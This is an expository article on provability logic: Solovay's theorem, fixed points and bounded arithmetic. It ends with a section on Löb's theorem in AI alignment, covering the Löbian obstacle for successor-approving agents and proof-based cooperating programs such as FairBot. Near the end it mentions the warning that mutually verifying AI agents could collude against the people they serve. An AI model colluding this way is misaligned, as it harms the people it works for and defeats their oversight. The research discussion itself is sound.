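According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest known statement of Löb's axiom as a modal principle appeared in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. It was unrelated to arithmetic. Krister Segerberg was also unaware of the connection with arithmetic when he proved in 1971 that GL is complete, meaning that it proves every formula valid on all transitive frames without infinite ascending chains. De Jongh and Saul Kripke proved the same result independently. Segerberg also showed that if GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite tree in which the worlds accessible from a given world are those above it.

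Robert Solovay used these trees in 1976 to prove that a formula A is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves A under every choice of arithmetical sentences for the variables. The line-by-line check above proves one direction. The other direction means that GL includes every general principle about provability that PA can prove and the modal language can express.

Solovay's proof turns a tree into sentences of arithmetic. This outline is based on *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh 1998). Suppose GL does not prove A, so that A is false at the root of some finite tree. We number the worlds from 1, the root, and add a new world 0 below them all. We then define a function h from numbers to worlds, starting at 0. At step x, h moves to a world w accessible from its current position if x codes a PA proof that h does not finally settle at w. Otherwise it stays where it is. The definition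 refers to proofs about h itself, which a version of the diagonal lemma allows.

Because h only moves upwards in a finite tree, it must settle somewhere, and it never leaves 0. If it settled at another world w, it would have moved there because PA proved that it does not settle there, and PA proves no falsehoods. But PA cannot prove, for any other world w, that h does not settle at w. If it could, it would have infinitely many proofs of this, since one can pad any proof with extra lines, and h would have to leave 0.

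Finally, let each variable p stand for the sentence "h settles at a world where p is true". One can then show that for every world w in the original tree, PA plus "h settles at w" proves the formulas that are true at w and refutes those that are false. Since A is false at world 1, PA plus "h settles at 1" refutes A. This theory is consistent, so PA does not prove A.

For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, because this formula is false at a world that has access to one world where p is true and another where p is false. Solovay's construction therefore produces a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, without starting from Gödel's sentence.

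For a long time, Solovay's theorem had essentially one proof. Icard and Joosten (2020), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, recall that when someone asked a mailing list for important theorems with essentially one proof, Giovanni Sambin offered Solovay's. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gives a new approach. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, keep Solovay's basic idea but start from the search for a GL proof instead of from models. They treat this search as a game between a player who tries to prove the formula and one who tries to refute it. If the formula has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy in the form of a finite tree, which they encode in arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi have checked Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Their project includes a proof of the second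 incompleteness theorem within arithmetic itself, whereas Paulson had worked in a theory of finite sets.

Solovay also determined which formulas are true under every choice of sentences, whether or not PA proves them. They are the theorems of a logic called S, whose axioms are the theorems of GL together with □A → A for every A. S includes □A → A because the soundness statements for PA are all true. Its only rule is modus ponens. It cannot have necessitation, because then □⊥ → ⊥ would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow.

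An algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, although none can decide which sentences PA proves. Given a formula, it is enough to search for a counterexample among trees whose depth is bounded in terms of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved using memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. K and S4 have the same complexity.

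### Self-reference without the diagonal lemma

PA has sentences such as γ and η because of the diagonal lemma. In 1975 de Jongh and Sambin independently proved that GL can describe many such sentences without any self-reference, although Icard and Joosten note that de Jongh never published his proof. Let A(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside the scope of □. The fixed point theorem states that there is a formula B, containing only the other variables of A(p), for which

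GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

Any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The restriction on p is necessary because ¬p has no fixed point and every formula is a fixed point of p.

| A(p) | Sentence in arithmetic | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| ¬□p | Gödel's sentence γ | ¬□⊥ |
| □p | Henkin's sentence η | any tautology |
| □¬p | a sentence equivalent to "my negation is provable" | □⊥ |
| □p → q | the sentence λ in Löb's proof, with q for φ | □q → q |

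In the first row, the theorem shows that every Gödel sentence for the standard predicate is equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA, so all such sentences are equivalent to one another. The second row gives Löb's answer to Henkin, since PA proves every tautology. The last row shows that λ, which looked artificial, is equivalent to the soundness statement for φ.

The theorem does not eliminate all self-reference from the subject. It doesn't cover sentences built with Rosser's predicate, which compares the Gödel numbers of proofs, or replace the self-reference in Solovay's proof. Icard and Joosten study the case where the variables stand only for sentences built from ⊥, → and □. PA then proves additional principles, such as □(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p), that are not theorems of GL. Solovay's theorem therefore needs sentences outside this class.

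### Other theories

Solovay's theorem holds for PA and for any other theory that has a suitable list of axioms, proves induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, proves that 2ˣ exists for every x, and proves no false Σ₁ sentences. ZF set theory proves far more than PA, but if it proves no false Σ₁ sentences, it has the same provability logic. The theorem can fail for theories that do prove false Σ₁ sentences. For example, PA + □⊥ is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic is GL with □⊥ as a further axiom.

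It is still unknown whether GL is complete for some weaker theories. The best-studied example is IΔ₀ + Ω₁, which has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. It proves that x raised to the power log x always exists, but not that 2ˣ does. The theorems of GL hold for provability in this theory, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to it, but its provability predicate might also obey principles that GL does not prove.

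The difficulty is that Solovay's proof uses the general fact behind the third derivability condition, that σ → □σ is provable for every Σ₁ formula σ. Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993), in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic*, point out that if IΔ₀ + Ω₁ proved this for formulas with free variables, NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt this equality, which would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short, easily checked proofs, the "no" answers do too. A proof for sentences alone might be enough, and Berarducci and Verbrugge could not rule out such a proof.

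They did carry out Solovay's construction for some trees. These trees may branch any number of times above the root, but at each branching point at most one of the next worlds may have further worlds above it. Any formula that is false at the root of such a tree is therefore not a general principle of provability in IΔ₀ + Ω₁. The question remains open for other trees. Becker and Sierra Miranda's new proof does not settle it, since they too assume a theory with exponentiation.

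## Why writers on AI alignment cite Löb's theorem

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Writers on the subject use Löb's theorem in two ways, both of which involve its hypothesis, PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Some want to design an agent that can approve its own replacement. Such an agent needs soundness statements, □φ → φ, for sentences φ that it has not proved, but by Löb's theorem it can prove such a statement only if it can also prove φ. Others study programs that read each other's source code. One can write these programs so that PA proves □φ → φ, where φ states that they cooperate, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves φ.

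### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent with a goal G and a theory T that includes PA. The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G, which means "if I do b, the goal is achieved". Suppose the agent can build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule. Let b now be any action available to the successor, and let □ mean provability in T.

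1. The agent may build the successor only if T proves that the successor's action will achieve G, whichever action it turns out to be.
2. The agent can inspect the successor's code, so T proves that the successor takes b only if □(b → G).
3. To conclude that b achieves G, the agent has to get from □(b → G) to b → G. This step is the soundness statement for b → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that soundness statement only if it proves b → G.

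Knowing that the successor acts only on proof therefore doesn't help. The agent must itself prove b → G for every action b that the successor might take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle matters most when the successor is more capable than its builder. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this case in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. A less capable agent has to reason about its successors in general terms, for instance from the fact that they act only on proofs, and the obstacle blocks this kind of reasoning.

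The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that all reason in PA and can continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the paired utility. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely. But suppose the next agent first looks for a proof that exploding has some high utility. PA is sound, so no such proof exists, and the next agent will not explode at this step. For the present agent to prove this, PA would have to prove that a particular sentence is unprovable, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

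### Two workarounds

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with all the soundness statements for T₀. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because T₁ proves every instance of step 3. That successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker theory. A designer who wants ten generations can start with T₁₀, but the agent that ends up with T₀ can approve no further successor on these grounds. Each generation also reasons in a weaker theory than the one before, which is undesirable for agents meant to improve themselves.

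Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a theory that can be passed on unchanged. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for each formula φ(x):

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the goal is that nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps, and that the successor takes over after one step. The successor acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after the handover. The axiom lets its builder conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps after the handover. If the first step is also safe, nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps, as the goal requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

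The new axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they hold trivially. When κ is n + 1, they state that whatever T proves about κ holds of n. This is true if T's axioms are true when κ is n. Löb's theorem does not rule this theory out, because T can derive only φ(κ − 1) from the provability of φ(κ).

The drawback is that the goal must have a time limit that can absorb the loss. If the goal is that someone eventually presses a button, the builder must assume κ > 0 to conclude that the successor will achieve it. The builder's own builder must assume κ > 1, and so on.

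Complete trust would bring a different problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent that must eventually press a button could reason that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and so leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, the button is never pressed. *Vingean Reflection*, a post on open problems, reports that existing proposals solve both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but calls them "by no means satisfactory". Other results restrict the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves when they can prove some basic facts about their environment, and that causal graphs with a specific structure are one environment where they can prove those facts.

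If T is sound, a successor that acts on proofs in T will achieve its goal whenever it acts, but the agent cannot prove this in T. This limit does not show that the agent or its successor is untrustworthy. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because a theory that satisfies the derivability conditions and proves all its own soundness statements is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, true or false.

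### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make them defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

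FairBot instead bases its choice on what its opponent does, cooperating if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against itself, each copy's cooperation seems to depend on a proof that the other cooperates, so one might expect both to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and none both guessed the outcome and gave a valid argument for it.

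Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, PA ⊢ φ ↔ □φ. So φ is a Henkin sentence, and whether FairBot cooperates with itself is Henkin's question about φ. PA proves φ by Löb's theorem, so the proof FairBot looks for exists, and FairBot cooperates. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues published this result in 2014.

The programs need not be identical. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, takes φ to be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, it proves that each program cooperates, so each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so both cooperate.

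FairBot also cannot be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and because PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate. The soundness of PA is an assumption in our reasoning about FairBot. FairBot itself does not have to prove it, so the Löbian obstacle does not affect FairBot.

The obstacle returns if a program has to prove that another program will *not* find a proof. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove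 that it has no proof of this statement, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that PrudentBot therefore has to run this check in a stronger theory. PA with ¬□⊥ as an extra axiom is enough.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch defined FairBotₖ, which looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, in a version of PA that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations.

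Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem applies to a formula p(k) and a computable function f that grows fast enough. If the system proves □p(k) → p(k) for every k, where □p(k) means that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some number k̂. In a system whose proofs are efficient to encode and check, f only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths:

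| Step | Length of the new proof |
|---|---|
| combining a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ | the sum of the two lengths, plus a constant |
| putting a particular number k into a general theorem | a fixed length plus about log k |
| proving that φ has a proof of at most k characters, given that it does | about a constant times k, by Critch's estimate |

In place of λ, Critch uses a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. For large k, all the steps up to "p(k) is provable" then fit within f(k) characters, and the hypothesis gives p(k). This gives a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only about log k characters, so ψ(k) has a proof of fewer than g(k) characters once k is large enough, and p(k) follows.

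For FairBotₖ, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself" and f(k) is k. The hypothesis holds because FairBotₖ cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof. So FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for all large k. Critch extends the result to any two programs, however they are written, that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other does, if their limits on proof length are large enough.

The same reasoning can lead to mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBotₖ. If p(k) is the statement "CUPOD defects against itself", a short enough proof of p(k) makes p(k) true, so by the same reasoning such a proof exists when k is large.

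Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean, building on the library of formalized logic that Saitou and Noguchi started. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. An earlier Lean project by Berns had covered Bárász and colleagues' programs, which have no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues also refuted one of Critch, Dennis and Russell's examples and solved an open problem by showing that when FairBotₖ meets CUPOD, FairBotₖ defects and CUPOD cooperates. Their proof system is symmetric in the two actions, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange turns FairBotₖ into CUPOD and vice versa, so the two programs must play opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects.

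Nobody has yet determined how large k must be. Levine poses a general version of this question as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of φ can be when □φ → φ has a proof with k symbols. With a polynomial bound and explicit constants, a programmer could work out how much proof search to allow. Finding k̂ for a specific system requires that the system itself prove the inequalities between proof lengths, not just that they be true for large k, because the argument takes place inside the system.

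A second open question concerns searches that fail. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates with itself if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. In a sound system there is therefore no such proof, and the program defects. That it defects is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols, so the failure of a search cannot always be proved within the search's own length limit.

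Some matches depend on how much longer the proof must be. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CUPOD. It cooperates with FairBotₖ only because its search fails, and FairBotₖ would have to prove that failure in at most k symbols. Whether it can is related to how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that this number is at least n to some positive power. It is unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

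Levine cites Löb's theorem as relevant to AI safety because AI agents increasingly deal with one another, and so do Duclaux and colleagues. Both sources also warn that agents able to verify each other's intentions could collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Levine describes an alternative to proofs, in which a program simulates its opponent and responds to the result, but sometimes acts without simulating so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. Its proponents consider it more robust than the approach based on Löb's theorem.

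### Objections to the Löbian obstacle

An agent that cannot prove its successor reliable may still be able to prove "if I am reliable, so is my successor". T can prove this easily when both agents use T, and it gives a human designer who already trusts T a good reason to approve the successor. It is not enough for the agent, whose rule requires an unconditional proof that the goal will be achieved. Relaxing the rule to allow conditional proofs helps for only one generation. Let Σ be the conjunction of the soundness statements that the agent needs, one for each action open to the successor, and let the agent act on a proof of Σ → (b → G). This is the same as acting on a proof of b → G in the theory T + Σ. If the successor follows the relaxed rule too, the agent needs soundness statements for T + Σ, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory as well.

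Another proposal is to change the logic so that one of the derivability conditions fails. Dropping distribution or □φ → □□φ does not help, because a theory that proves every soundness statement □φ → φ is inconsistent if it keeps necessitation. Gödel's sentence γ is equivalent to its own soundness statement, so the theory proves γ. By necessitation it also proves □γ, which contradicts γ. The theory would have to drop necessitation, and an agent using it could then prove a sentence without being able to prove that the sentence is provable.

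Modal logics of knowledge such as S4 have both □p → p and necessitation. They are consistent because their language cannot form sentences like γ. An agent that reasons about source code needs enough arithmetic to form such sentences. The agent might need soundness statements only about its successor's actions, and a weaker □ might be enough for these. But ordinary provability meets all three conditions, so the weaker □ would have to mean something other than "a proof exists", and the successor would have to act on that instead of on proofs.

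The most serious objection is that AI systems learn from data and weigh probabilities rather than wait for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the model as the best then available for abstract reasoning about a successor. The post that announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, also presents the obstacle as a starting point for work on harder problems, including the lack of a probabilistic version. It attributes this lack to non-monotonicity, because new evidence can lower a probability but cannot invalidate a proof.

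*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, and the paper sketches some first results on this question. Its agents maximize expected utility using updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, it never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, because some policy without self-modification leads to the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

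In another version, the agent chooses each action separately. To show that it will not want to modify itself, they have to assume that it never gets stuck with choices that look best one at a time but are worse overall. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and then try weaker assumptions. So avoiding the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not by itself explain why an agent should trust its successor.

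Even so, some interest has moved to probabilistic agents. The post *seeking collaborators* reports a limited result of this kind for agents based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One participant in the discussion of the post wrote, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", explaining that the probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious.
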